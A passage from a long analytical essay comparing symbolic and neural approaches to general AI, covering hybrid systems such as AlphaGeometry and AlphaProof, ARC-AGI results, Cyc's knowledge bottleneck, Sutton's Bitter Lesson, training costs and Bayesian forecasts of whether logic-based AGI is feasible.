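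Marcus wants explicit symbols because he thinks neural networks fail on problems unlike their training data and cannot reason reliably without symbolic components. The first claim has become harder to maintain as a general rule, since the best models now solve new mathematical problems and planning tasks with meaningless names. His complaint about reliability is still a good one. The length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time has been growing about as fast as the length of those they can complete 50% of the time, which is a reason to expect more reliable models later, but people who need reliable results today still have to check the models' work.

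Much of this dispute comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether a language model is a working general-purpose system. By the four tests it is, and it does much better on them than anything in the symbolic tradition. One model covers more kinds of task than all of Soar's agents combined, it is competent at many of them, and many outsiders have tested and used it. Its weakest result is on learning, where it passes only in part, though that is enough for a working prototype. A user can teach it a task in plain English or let it save notes for later, but lasting improvement to the model itself usually requires its developers to retrain it.

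Being human-level in everything is a much stricter standard, and no such system meets it at the end of 2026. A few clear failures are enough to rule it out, and the rejected papers, METR's useless evaluations and the zeros in law are clear failures. A high score in one area is also weaker evidence of other abilities in a language model than in a person. For example, a person who could solve nearly every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 would probably also know when a research project needed a better dataset.

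## Systems that join neural networks to symbolic engines

Hybrid systems, also called neurosymbolic systems, divide the work between a neural network and a symbolic engine. Some do much better than either part would alone, and defenders of symbolic AI cite them as support for their approach. The strength of that support depends on what the symbolic engine contributes, which ranges from nearly all the reasoning to only running a calculation or checking an answer the network has found.

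### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, proves theorems in plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the task of proving that a triangle *ABC* in which *AB* = *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*.

1. A deduction engine applies its rules to the given facts, adds every new fact it can derive, and continues until it proves the goal or nothing new follows. Here it gets stuck.
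2. A language model reads the problem and proposes one extra point, *D*, the midpoint of *BC*.
3. The engine resumes with two more facts, that *BD* = *DC* and that *D* lies on *BC*. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* now have the same three side lengths, so their angles match, and the angle at *B* equals the angle at *C*.

If the engine gets stuck again, the language model proposes another point or line. Choosing a useful one is the hard part, because there are infinitely many possibilities and most are useless.

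The engine's rules have the same if-then form as the rule about Dallas and Austin, plus a component that solves equations about angles, ratios and distances. The engine also produced all of the language model's training data. The team generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, let the engine derive whatever followed, and traced each result back to the premises it needed. This produced 100 million theorems. In about 9% of them, the proof used a point that the theorem itself didn't mention, and the model learned from these cases which additions are useful.

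### Thirty olympiad problems

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and removed or replaced parts of it to find out what each contributed. The engine alone solved 14 problems. It solved 18 with hand-made heuristics for adding points and 25 with the language model, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9. GPT-4 solved none when it wrote whole proofs in English.

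The symbolic side is stronger than this comparison suggests. In 1978 the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published an algebraic method that needs no extra points. It gives every point coordinates and turns the theorem into polynomial equations. For the triangle above, put *B* at (0, 0), *C* at (*c*, 0) and *A* at (*x*, *y*). Then *AB* = *AC* becomes *x*² + *y*² = (*x* − *c*)² + *y*², which simplifies to *c*(*c* − 2*x*) = 0. *B* and *C* are different points, so *c* is not 0 and *x* = *c*/2. The angles at *B* and *C* are equal if *y*/*x* = *y*/(*c* − *x*), which is true when *x* = *c*/2.

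Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used it to solve 15 on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds each. Wu's method and the deduction engine have different strengths, and together they solved 21. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve.

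Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, removed the neural network. They wrote a deduction engine about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, which solved 25 problems by trying thousands of sets of randomly chosen points. Their full system, HAGeo, gives priority to points with a special property, such as those where three lines meet, and solved 28.

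| Method | Uses a neural network | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method alone | No | 15 |
| Engine with points from GPT-4 | Yes | 15 |
| Engine with hand-made heuristics | No | 18 |
| Engine and Wu's method | No | 21 |
| Faster engine with random points | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |

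Duan and colleagues report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong because a step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line; errors in a symbolic engine's code can let such steps through. On a larger set of 409 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, adding points at random solved 50%, and HAGeo solved 64%. The size of the gap is uncertain because Duan and colleagues built that set themselves and ran AlphaGeometry with a much smaller search than DeepMind had used. It is still hard to argue that AlphaGeometry's results required a neural network.

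The neural components have improved since then. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that the next version solved 42 of 50 problems, which cover all the olympiad's geometry from 2000 to 2024. Its symbolic engine alone solved 16. When they asked its language models to write complete proofs without the engine, most of the steps were valid but no whole proof was.

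The symbolic engine accounts for most of AlphaGeometry's success, but the system solves only geometry problems. The formal language used by its second version still can't express about 12% of olympiad geometry problems, including those about solid figures or inequalities. Translating the rest into that language is also difficult to automate. Google's Gemini model translated 33 of 44 problems.

### AlphaProof and Lean

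Lean covers mathematics much more broadly. It is a formal language with a program that checks proofs written in it. The user states a theorem and then enters commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. For example, to prove that there is a prime number larger than *n*, the user can use a tactic to introduce *p* as the smallest factor of *n*! + 1 other than 1. The user then has to prove that *p* is prime and larger than *n*. Once nothing remains to be proved, Lean's kernel, the part that users have to trust, checks the whole proof.

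*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to choose tactics. A neural network with 3 billion weights suggests several tactics and estimates how much work is left, and a search tries the most promising ones in Lean. To give AlphaProof statements to practise on, a language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from the results that Lean confirmed. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

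AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 olympiad, including the hardest in the contest. Together with AlphaGeometry2, it reached the silver-medal standard, one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed days of computing, while contestants get nine hours.

Lean plays a different role in AlphaProof than the symbolic engine does in AlphaGeometry. Lean can carry out routine steps, but the network has to find the idea behind a proof. Lean mainly provides reliable feedback, which allowed AlphaProof to train on millions of problems that had no written solution.

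### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

A year later, language models did better with proofs written in ordinary language instead of a formal one. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, each with full marks on five of the six problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' time limits with no internet, code or other tools, and three former medallists graded its proofs. OpenAI described it as a general reasoning model not built for the olympiad.

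The two contests had different problems, and OpenAI arranged its own grading, but this was still a large change in one year. A symbolic engine had seemed necessary to keep long proofs free of errors, but proofs at this level did not need one.

Lean became more useful for checking finished work. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three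 manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

Lean can catch errors of this kind, which is useful because few mathematicians have time to referee hundreds of papers. It can't check whether a result is new or important, or whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Planners likewise can't detect when a PDDL file misdescribes the problem.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

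Mathematics suits symbolic engines unusually well, so it helps to look at a test that doesn't come with a formal language. François Chollet, then at Google, introduced one in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle in what is now ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this example, G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

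```
Input           Output
. G G G .       . G G G .
. G . G .       . G Y G .
. G G G .       . G G G .
. . G . .       . . G . .
```

The rule is to colour any enclosed black area yellow. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't prepare by memorising rules.

One approach is program synthesis, which automatically searches for a program that fits a specification, here the example pairs. Johan Sokrates Wind used it to win the first public contest in 2020. He wrote 142 grid functions by hand, such as cropping or filling a shape, and his program searched for combinations that turned each example input into its output. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles without a neural network.

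In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt replaced the hand-written functions with a language model, GPT-4o, which wrote thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. A computer ran the programs on the puzzle's examples to find those that worked. This hybrid scored 43% on hidden puzzles. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% by writing the answer grids directly. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

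Jeremy Berman's work compares programs with plain language more directly. In 2024 he had a language model write and improve Python programs, and scored 53.6%. In 2025 he had a model write and improve English instructions instead, and scored 79.6%. Some of the gain came from switching to a stronger model, but the Python programs were clearly not essential.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on it by itself. The company Poetiq put the same model in a loop that generated, tested and revised solutions. This raised the score to 54% but cost nearly 40 times as much per puzzle. A few months later, in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

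ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores from September because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations from the game to the model, sends the model's actions back to the game and manages what the model remembers.

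| Harness | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with memory-management features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

Only the first score is comparable with other models' results. The difference shows that ordinary software around a model can greatly affect its score. But this is weak evidence for symbolic AI in McCarthy's sense, because managing a model's memory is not logical inference.

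### Language models that write and run code

The most common hybrid today is a language model that writes a program, runs it and uses the output. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives the example of Program-Aided Language models (PAL), in which a language model turns a question into Python code, the computer executes the code, and a language model puts the result into words. For a question such as how many Fridays fall on the 13th in a given century, this is much more reliable than having the model work out the answer without running code. It also handles a much wider range of problems than AlphaGeometry, because Python can express any computation. But the language model still has to understand the question and choose the method, and the interpreter will run a program even if its logic is wrong.

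Symbolic components can also reduce the training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher at MIT, built a system that answers questions about pictures, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network recognises the objects and a symbolic program works out the relations. Mao told *Nature* that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while hers needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. This is probably a clearer advantage than any in the olympiad results, though someone has to know in advance which relations matter.

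### Language models as knowledge engineers

If the main obstacle to Cyc and the expert systems was the labor of writing knowledge by hand, language models might remove it. They have been useful in small tests with Soar, but an early attempt with Cyc went badly. According to Scientific American, GPT-3 translated a sentence about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into CycL that looked convincing but meant that the date was touching the object.

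In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (2026), Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues tried the newer model Claude 4.5 with OntoAgent, a cognitive architecture they had developed over decades. OntoAgent has about 9,000 concepts and a dictionary of 30,000 word senses. Its language analyser processed a short text on replacing a fuse aboard a ship and flagged six unknown words, two missing senses and the phrase "power panel". Its partial analysis of the text narrowed down what these could mean. For example, the fuse goes into the "holder", so a holder must be something one can insert things into. Claude defined it as a container used for holding.

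"Power panel" was harder because OntoAgent had classified a panel as a building board. Claude created a new concept for a device with a door and circuit breakers that distributes electricity. Claude wrote nine dictionary entries and two concepts in total, and all passed a check against OntoAgent's existing constraints.

The entries look sensible, but the check is weak evidence that they are correct. It confirms, for instance, that a circuit breaker is a physical object and can therefore be part of a panel, but any other physical object, such as a teapot, would pass too. The language model also handled every step of the acquisition in this experiment, even those better suited to a symbolic program, so the validation was not clearly independent. Nirenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured accuracy at scale or tested abstract or metaphorical language. They want people to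 review new entries instead of writing them, which would help only if reviewing takes much less time than writing. They haven't measured that either.

### Who deserves the credit

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) see these hybrid systems as support for symbolic AI. They argue that AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof succeeded by adding the reliable reasoning that neural networks lack, and that companies do the same when they give chatbots code interpreters. In their view, the public then credits the neural network with abilities that partly come from the tools. They call hybrids a promising "and perhaps only" way to overcome the limits of purely neural or purely symbolic systems, but don't expect them to be sufficient for general intelligence.

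Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, disagrees. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods that use search and learning to exploit large amounts of computing have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He told *Nature* that adding a symbolic, hand-crafted element "is probably a mistake". On this reading, a language model that runs Python is a neural system using a tool, as a mathematician uses a calculator.

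The geometry results don't clearly favor either side. A fast symbolic engine using random points matched AlphaGeometry, which supports both symbolic deduction and the brute computing that Sutton recommends. With human-written heuristics, HAGeo then solved three more problems.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Belle and Marcus concede that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts as a symbolic engine in the way a logic solver does. If it does, almost every current chatbot is a hybrid, and the claim that AI needs symbols becomes nearly as empty as the broad reading of Newell and Simon's hypothesis, on which every computer is a symbol system. The narrower claim, that neural networks can't reason well without a separate engine, is more interesting, but the evidence for it has weakened. The planning failures that Belle and Marcus cite date from 2022, and newer models have since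 matched good planners.

The two parts of a general-purpose hybrid are also unequal, because its breadth comes almost entirely from the neural part, even when the symbolic part makes the system more accurate. A language model can answer questions, write text and prove olympiad theorems without Python, but without the model, Python does nothing until a person writes a program.

Researchers could settle more of this by testing each new generation of models on fresh problems with and without symbolic tools, using the same total computing in both cases. If Belle and Marcus are right, models should continue to do much worse without the tools, even as the models improve. If their critics are right, the gap should shrink, as it seems to have done in olympiad mathematics and the grid puzzles. Researchers should also try replacing the neural part with something simpler, as Duan and colleagues did,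 because a hybrid's success doesn't show that it needed both parts.

It is harder to tell from outside whether a model's training relied on symbolic programs. A model that uses no tools in an exam may have learned to reason from millions of answers that a symbolic program checked, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its 2025 olympiad model to rule this out. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with feedback from programs such as Lean and the other with feedback only from people or other neural networks. If only the first copy learned to reason reliably, symbolic methods would deserve much of the credit, even though the finished system contained none.

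## What the cases share and where they differ

The main systems compare as follows on the four tests.

| System | Breadth | Competence | New tasks without a programmer | Outside tests or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver | Eleven kinds of task | Small problems only | No | Little |
| Modern planners | Anything written in PDDL | High | No | Yes, in competitions |
| MYCIN and XCON | One job each | Expert level | No | Yes |
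| Cyc | Many subjects | Middling | No | One exam, paying customers |
| Soar | Many agents, one job each | High in flight simulation | Slightly | Yes, by the US military |
| NARS | Broad in principle | Weak evidence | Partly | Little |
| OpenCog Hyperon | Broad, through a language model | Unclear | Through a language model | Little |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Nine small games | Good at eight | Mostly | Public code |
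| AlphaGeometry | Plane geometry | Olympiad medal level | No | Yes |
| Large language models | Very broad | High but uneven | Partly | Yes, by hundreds of millions |

The symbolic systems do worst on learning. Rathi, drawing on work by Goertzel's group, also puts learning first in a list of typical weaknesses of symbolic architectures. Planners are competent at a broad range of tasks, but only after someone has written the PDDL files. Most of the other systems are either competent at one job or mediocre at many.

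Some entries don't fit the pattern. MC-AIXI-CTW learned its games by playing them, and a generous reader could give it at least partial credit on every test. But tic-tac-toe and three-card poker are toy problems, so it doesn't count as a working prototype, and it contains no logical statements. AlphaGeometry is partly neural but about as narrow as XCON, so learned weights alone don't make a system general. Language models only partly pass the test for learning.

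The pattern is also based on few serious attempts. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that only a few of the 84 architectures they reviewed, including Soar, ACT-R and NARS, explicitly pursue general intelligence.

The pattern has at least five rival explanations. One way to check each is to find a case where the supposed obstacle was small or absent and see whether a general system followed.

### Hand-written knowledge

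Expert systems and Cyc both suffered from the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, so perhaps people can't write down enough of what a general system has to know.

The number of assertions was probably not the problem. Liu's totals of $200 million and 30 million assertions come to just under $7 each, and after 2015 each new one cost closer to 70 cents. At that price, the 70 million still missing from Lenat's target of 100 million would have cost about $49 million. This estimate is low, since many of the later assertions covered one customer's business and may have been unusually easy to write. Still, a government or a large company could have paid for the rest.

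Nobody knew whether 100 million would be enough, and Cyc still needed new knowledge as it grew. In 2016, when Lenat considered Cyc largely finished, MIT Technology Review reported that each new application still required interviews with experts and a search through the customer's documents. In one project, Cyc identified a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and it had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. That rule is sensible in an office but wrong on a train. Cyc can limit such a rule to a particular context, but only after someone notices that the limit is needed.

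No one has yet removed this obstacle from a broad logic-based system. The closest attempts are the experiments in which language models wrote rules for Soar or concepts for OntoAgent, but they are too small to be conclusive.

### Search

The combinatorial explosion explains some failures well. It kept GPS to small problems, and it makes the computable version of AIXI useless in practice. It doesn't explain why MYCIN and XCON were narrow, since they needed very little search.

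Adding knowledge also makes search harder, because more rules can apply at each step. Suppose ten rules apply at each step of a six-step proof. There are 10⁶, or a million, sequences to try. If a larger knowledge base raises the number of rules to 100 per step, there are 10¹² sequences, a million times as many. So a program can get slower as it learns more, unless it also learns which knowledge to ignore. Cyc's builders dealt with this by adding more than a thousand specialised modules, which required more programming.

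### Symbols without perception

Another explanation is that the symbols in these programs had no connection to the things they stood for. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a purely symbolic system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Lenat was unimpressed by this kind of worry and thought that giving Cyc a body would only delay the project.

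Kotseruba and Tsotsos write that symbolic systems excel at planning and reasoning but cope less well with changing environments and sensory input. This could explain why a logic-based system makes a poor household robot.

It is a less convincing explanation of why Cyc couldn't read. GPT-3 had no camera or body and learned from text alone, yet it was much broader than any symbolic system. Shakey and TacAir-Soar did have a connection to the world, but neither became general. Shakey could see and push its boxes, and TacAir-Soar's symbol for an enemy aircraft affected how it flew.

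A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. Perhaps a symbol needs a rich connection to its uses, and text can supply much of that connection. GPT-3 was trained on a huge number of sentences in which people used the word "sheep", while Cyc had only the statements about sheep that its staff had written or that followed from them. In this form, though, the argument is close to the complaint about hand-written knowledge.

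### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, offers a broader explanation, based on four fields:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later, with the addition that programs learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves.
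- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, some teams used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did far more computation.
- **Vision.** Researchers once programmed computers to look for edges or simple solid shapes, and neural networks have since replaced those methods.

Sutton argues that in each field, building in human knowledge helped at first, then stopped helping, and eventually got in the way. The breakthrough came from search and learning, which keep improving as computers get cheaper. Researchers miss this because the available computing power barely changes during one project, so they plan as if it were fixed.

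XCON fits this description well. It quickly succeeded at Digital, but then its rules became harder and harder to maintain. The essay, published a year before GPT-3, was also a good forecast. Li notes in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* that performance improved as a power law with model size, data and computation. Each gain of this kind also takes more resources than the last, but it spreads across many tasks at once, whereas extra computing takes a blind search only slightly further on one problem.

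However, search is one of Sutton's two winning methods, and much of symbolic AI is search. A chess program that examines millions of positions manipulates explicit symbols by stated rules. His lesson therefore counts against hand-written knowledge more than against symbols. It is also incomplete, because besides computing power a method needs material to learn from and a way to represent what it learns. Computing power alone did little for Japan's Fifth Generation project, and even MC-AIXI-CTW, which combines search with learning and has very little built in, got no further than small games.

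The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in the same month. He pointed out that people had designed vision networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, which is a form of built-in knowledge. Sutton partly concedes this in his essay when he lists "convolution and certain kinds of invariances" as what remains of such knowledge. HAGeo also fits his argument poorly, since human-written rules improved its search for geometry proofs.

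DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning but asks for what range of problems this holds. The question is a good one because Sutton's four fields all have a clear measure of success and either plenty of recorded data or, for games, an unlimited supply from self-play. We can learn less from them about problems with few examples and no agreed score, where language models are also weakest.

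Wolfram agrees with Lenat that a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. Language models suggest that Lenat was right about this but wrong to think that people had to enter the knowledge by hand.

### Money and computing power

Defenders of symbolic AI can also argue that it was short of money and computers after about 1990, when the market for expert systems had collapsed and Japan's project was nearing its end. Cyc is a good test of this argument because it kept going. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reports that for the first decade Lenat's backers wanted only one or two progress reports a year. Cycorp then stayed profitable and free of debt. But it was small, with 54 employees besides Lenat, and he estimated that perhaps half of its funding moved the project in the needed direction.

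Estimates from the time put the cost of training early language models far below Cyc's $200 million. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) estimates the cost for GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) gives a range for models with 1.5 billion weights, the size of GPT-2. Li, who works for a company that rents out computers, estimated the cost for GPT-3.

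| Model | Estimated cost | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $12,902–$43,008 | A week of rented computing on 32 chips | *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* |
| A model of GPT-2's size | $80,000–$1.6 million | From a single run to repeated runs with tuning | *The Cost of Training NLP Models* |
| GPT-3 | $4.6 million | One run at the lowest rental price | Li |

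On these figures, Cyc's budget would have paid for about 43 training runs of GPT-3, so Cyc didn't fail for lack of the few million dollars that one run cost. But a training run is only a small part of what it took to produce GPT-3.

Staff and failed experiments are among the costs left out. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that computing hardware for GPT-3 cost about $4 million over the model's development. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total development cost of the four models studied in this way, which implies a total of roughly $6–9 million for GPT-3.

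Even this estimate counts only the value that GPT-3's hardware lost while in use. Buying the machines costs ten to a hundred times as much. For the later GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run's share of that cost, plus electricity, came to $40 million.

The estimates also leave out decades of earlier research on neural networks, most of which OpenAI didn't pay for, and the development of graphics processors, which video games largely financed. Cyc benefited from earlier work on logic too, but its total includes most of its own false starts.

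The largest omission is probably the work of writing the training text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models, assuming minimum wages and the shortest feasible writing time. The estimates were 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. Applied to Li's figure for GPT-3, that is $46 million to $4.6 billion. Counted this way, GPT-3 may well have used more resources than Cyc. Cycorp paid people to write its knowledge base, while OpenAI got most of its text for almost nothing. Cycorp had access to the same text, but Cyc couldn't learn from it.

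Cyc's budget averaged about $5 million a year over 38 years, unadjusted for inflation. The whole project cost about a quarter of the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware, so a much larger effort might have done better. But neural networks also went through long periods with little money and slow computers, and they recovered. The very large sums arrived after language models had begun to look general, so a shortage of money can't be the main reason symbolic systems didn't reach that point first.

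### Impossible, or only not done

Of the five explanations, a shortage of money is the most hopeful for symbolic AI, because it implies only that nobody has paid for enough work. Sutton's lesson is less encouraging. It predicts that systems that learn will outperform those full of hand-built knowledge, though a slower method can still succeed eventually.

Sutton also makes the stronger claim that the complexity of the world is "endless" and people should stop trying to build it into AI systems. If he is right, no team will finish a knowledge base like Cyc's by hand. A program could still learn the logical statements, or a language model could write them. To rule that out, one would have to show that no finite set of statements is enough, and language models are evidence that a finite set can be. A trained model is a finite list of numbers and arithmetic steps, which someone could in principle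 write out as billions of logical statements. The result would be unreadable and logic-based only in a trivial sense. It is still unknown whether a readable set of statements could do the same job.

The mathematical limits on search apply equally to people and neural networks, so they don't show that a logic-based general AI is impossible. They do rule out an inference engine that quickly answers every question whose answer follows from its knowledge, but an engine that answers most of the questions people care about would be enough for a working system.

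If correct, the argument from perception would rule out a general system made of symbols alone, but not a hybrid in which a logical reasoner gets its information about the world from a neural network with a camera.

Two of the five explanations together cover most of the table: people had to write the knowledge by hand, and the systems had no good way to use cheap computing and existing text to produce more of it. Together they account for the expert systems and Cyc, and for why planners depend on PDDL. Search was also a serious obstacle, especially for GPS and AIXI. Perception and money seem to have mattered less, though the evidence on money comes mostly from one unusual company.

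### Solvers and proof checkers

Defenders of symbolic methods can reply, with good reason, that the table measures many of these programs against a goal they weren't built for. Nobody designed planners or proof checkers to learn from text, and these programs have become far better at the tasks they were designed for.

SAT solvers are probably the best example. They take a formula made of true-or-false variables and look for values that satisfy it. Engineers use them to look for faults in chip designs and software. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so trying them all is impractical beyond a few dozen variables. In the 1990s researchers found a much better method, conflict-driven clause learning. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier choices responsible and adds a rule against that combination. A rule that *A* and *D* can't both be true, for example,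 eliminates a quarter of all combinations.

Solvers of the early 1990s struggled with a few hundred variables, while today's can solve many industrial problems with over a million. As in planning, the gains come from exploiting the structure of real problems, and the worst cases are as hard as before. These programs reason entirely by logic and learn in a limited way from failed attempts.

The success of SAT solvers is good evidence against the claim that symbolic AI failed. It also weakens the explanation that search was the obstacle, since better methods did what faster computers alone could not. But McCarthy, Newell, Simon and Lenat all wanted a general system, and Lenat expected his to learn from text. A SAT solver still needs a person or another program to turn a problem into a formula, and nobody claims that it is generally intelligent.

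## What the missing prototypes say about whether such systems will be built

People have pursued logic-based general AI for about seventy years without producing a working prototype, so a forecaster today should be less confident than one in 1956 that such a system will be built. How much less confident depends mainly on how likely the approach was to have succeeded by now if it can work. None of the explanations for the lack of a prototype proves that such a system is impossible.

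### Updating on failure

The approach is feasible, as the term is used here, if continued effort would eventually produce a general system. Bayes' rule gives the probability of feasibility given that nobody has succeeded yet. The lack of success was certain if the approach is infeasible but not if it is feasible, so the forecaster has to estimate how likely it was in the second case.

Suppose she starts with even odds, and thinks there was a 20% chance of seeing no success by now if the approach is feasible. The new probability of feasibility is:

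(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%

If she thinks few people seriously tried, she might put that chance at 60% instead. Her probability that such systems are feasible then falls only to 0.3/0.8, or about 38%.

A person's conclusion depends as much on their initial estimate as on the evidence. With the 20% figure, someone who began 90% confident that the approach is feasible ends at 64%, and someone who began at 10% ends at about 2%, so they can agree completely about what happened and still disagree about feasibility.

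It is hard to say how much effort the record represents. Cyc counts as a failed attempt at generality, but XCON doesn't, because nobody designed it to be general.

Failures with a common cause are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures. If five serious projects each had a 30% chance of success given a feasible approach, and their chances were independent, all five would fail with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. Seeing them all fail would lower a 50% probability that the approach is feasible to 14%. But if all five depended on hand-written knowledge, and that alone decided whether they worked, they would succeed or fail together. The chance of all five failing would then be 70%, and the 50% probability would fall only to 41%. Hand-written knowledge probably was a common cause of several failures, so the symbolic record contains fewer independent tests than projects.

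### Years of research as trials

The weak point of this calculation is the 20% or 60%, which is only a guess so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) offers a more systematic way to choose it. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI arriving by a certain date. His estimates cover AGI by any method, but the same reasoning can apply to logic-based approaches alone.

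Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events with an unknown but constant chance. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a trial gives 64 failures, so the chance of AGI was 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. He rejects this result because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, and ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast.

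His solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance for the first year, *p*. In the simplest version, the chance of success next year after *n* failures is:

1 / (*n* + 1/*p*)

After 70 years of failure, a first-year chance of 1/50 falls by more than half, to 1/120, while a first-year chance of 1/300 falls by only about a fifth, to 1/370. Someone who chose 1/300 expected only even odds of success within 299 years, so 70 years of failure shouldn't surprise her much.

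Davidson concludes that past failure alone can't justify a very low forecast, which has to come mostly from a belief, held before the research began, that the task would take centuries. A forecaster can give each failure more weight by multiplying *n* by a constant. Davidson considers constants from 1 to 2 reasonable, and using 2 lowers the forecast from 1/120 to 1/190.

Bayes' rule requires the chance of 70 failures in a row if the approach is feasible. The formula also gives this chance, as (1/*p* − 1) / (1/*p* + 69). The table applies this to logic-based AI, starting with a 50% chance that the approach is feasible. The last column allows for the possibility that it is infeasible.

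| First-year chance, if feasible | No success in 70 years, if feasible | Feasible, given no success | Success in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/18.5 | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 1/50 | 41% | 29% | 4% |
| 1/106 | 60% | 38% | 4% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 45% | 2% |

The 20% in the first calculation is a strong assumption, because it requires a first-year chance of about one in 18. Only someone very optimistic would have given that chance in 1956.

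The last column barely changes from row to row because someone who expected quick success has to lower her belief in feasibility more, which roughly cancels her optimism about speed. The starting odds make a bigger difference. With a first-year chance of 1/50, a forecaster who began at 10% should now put the probability of success within 20 years at about 0.6%, and one who began at 90% should put it at about 11%. A forecaster can also think success is unlikely in the next two decades and still believe the approach may well work one day.

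To choose *p*, Davidson compared AGI with other kinds of project. Mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170, roughly the share of notable open conjectures resolved each year. Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build suggested values from 1/3,000 to 1/50. He settled on about 1/300 for AGI, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The figure for logic alone should be lower for the same standard of generality, since logic is only one possible route.

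### What to count and when to start

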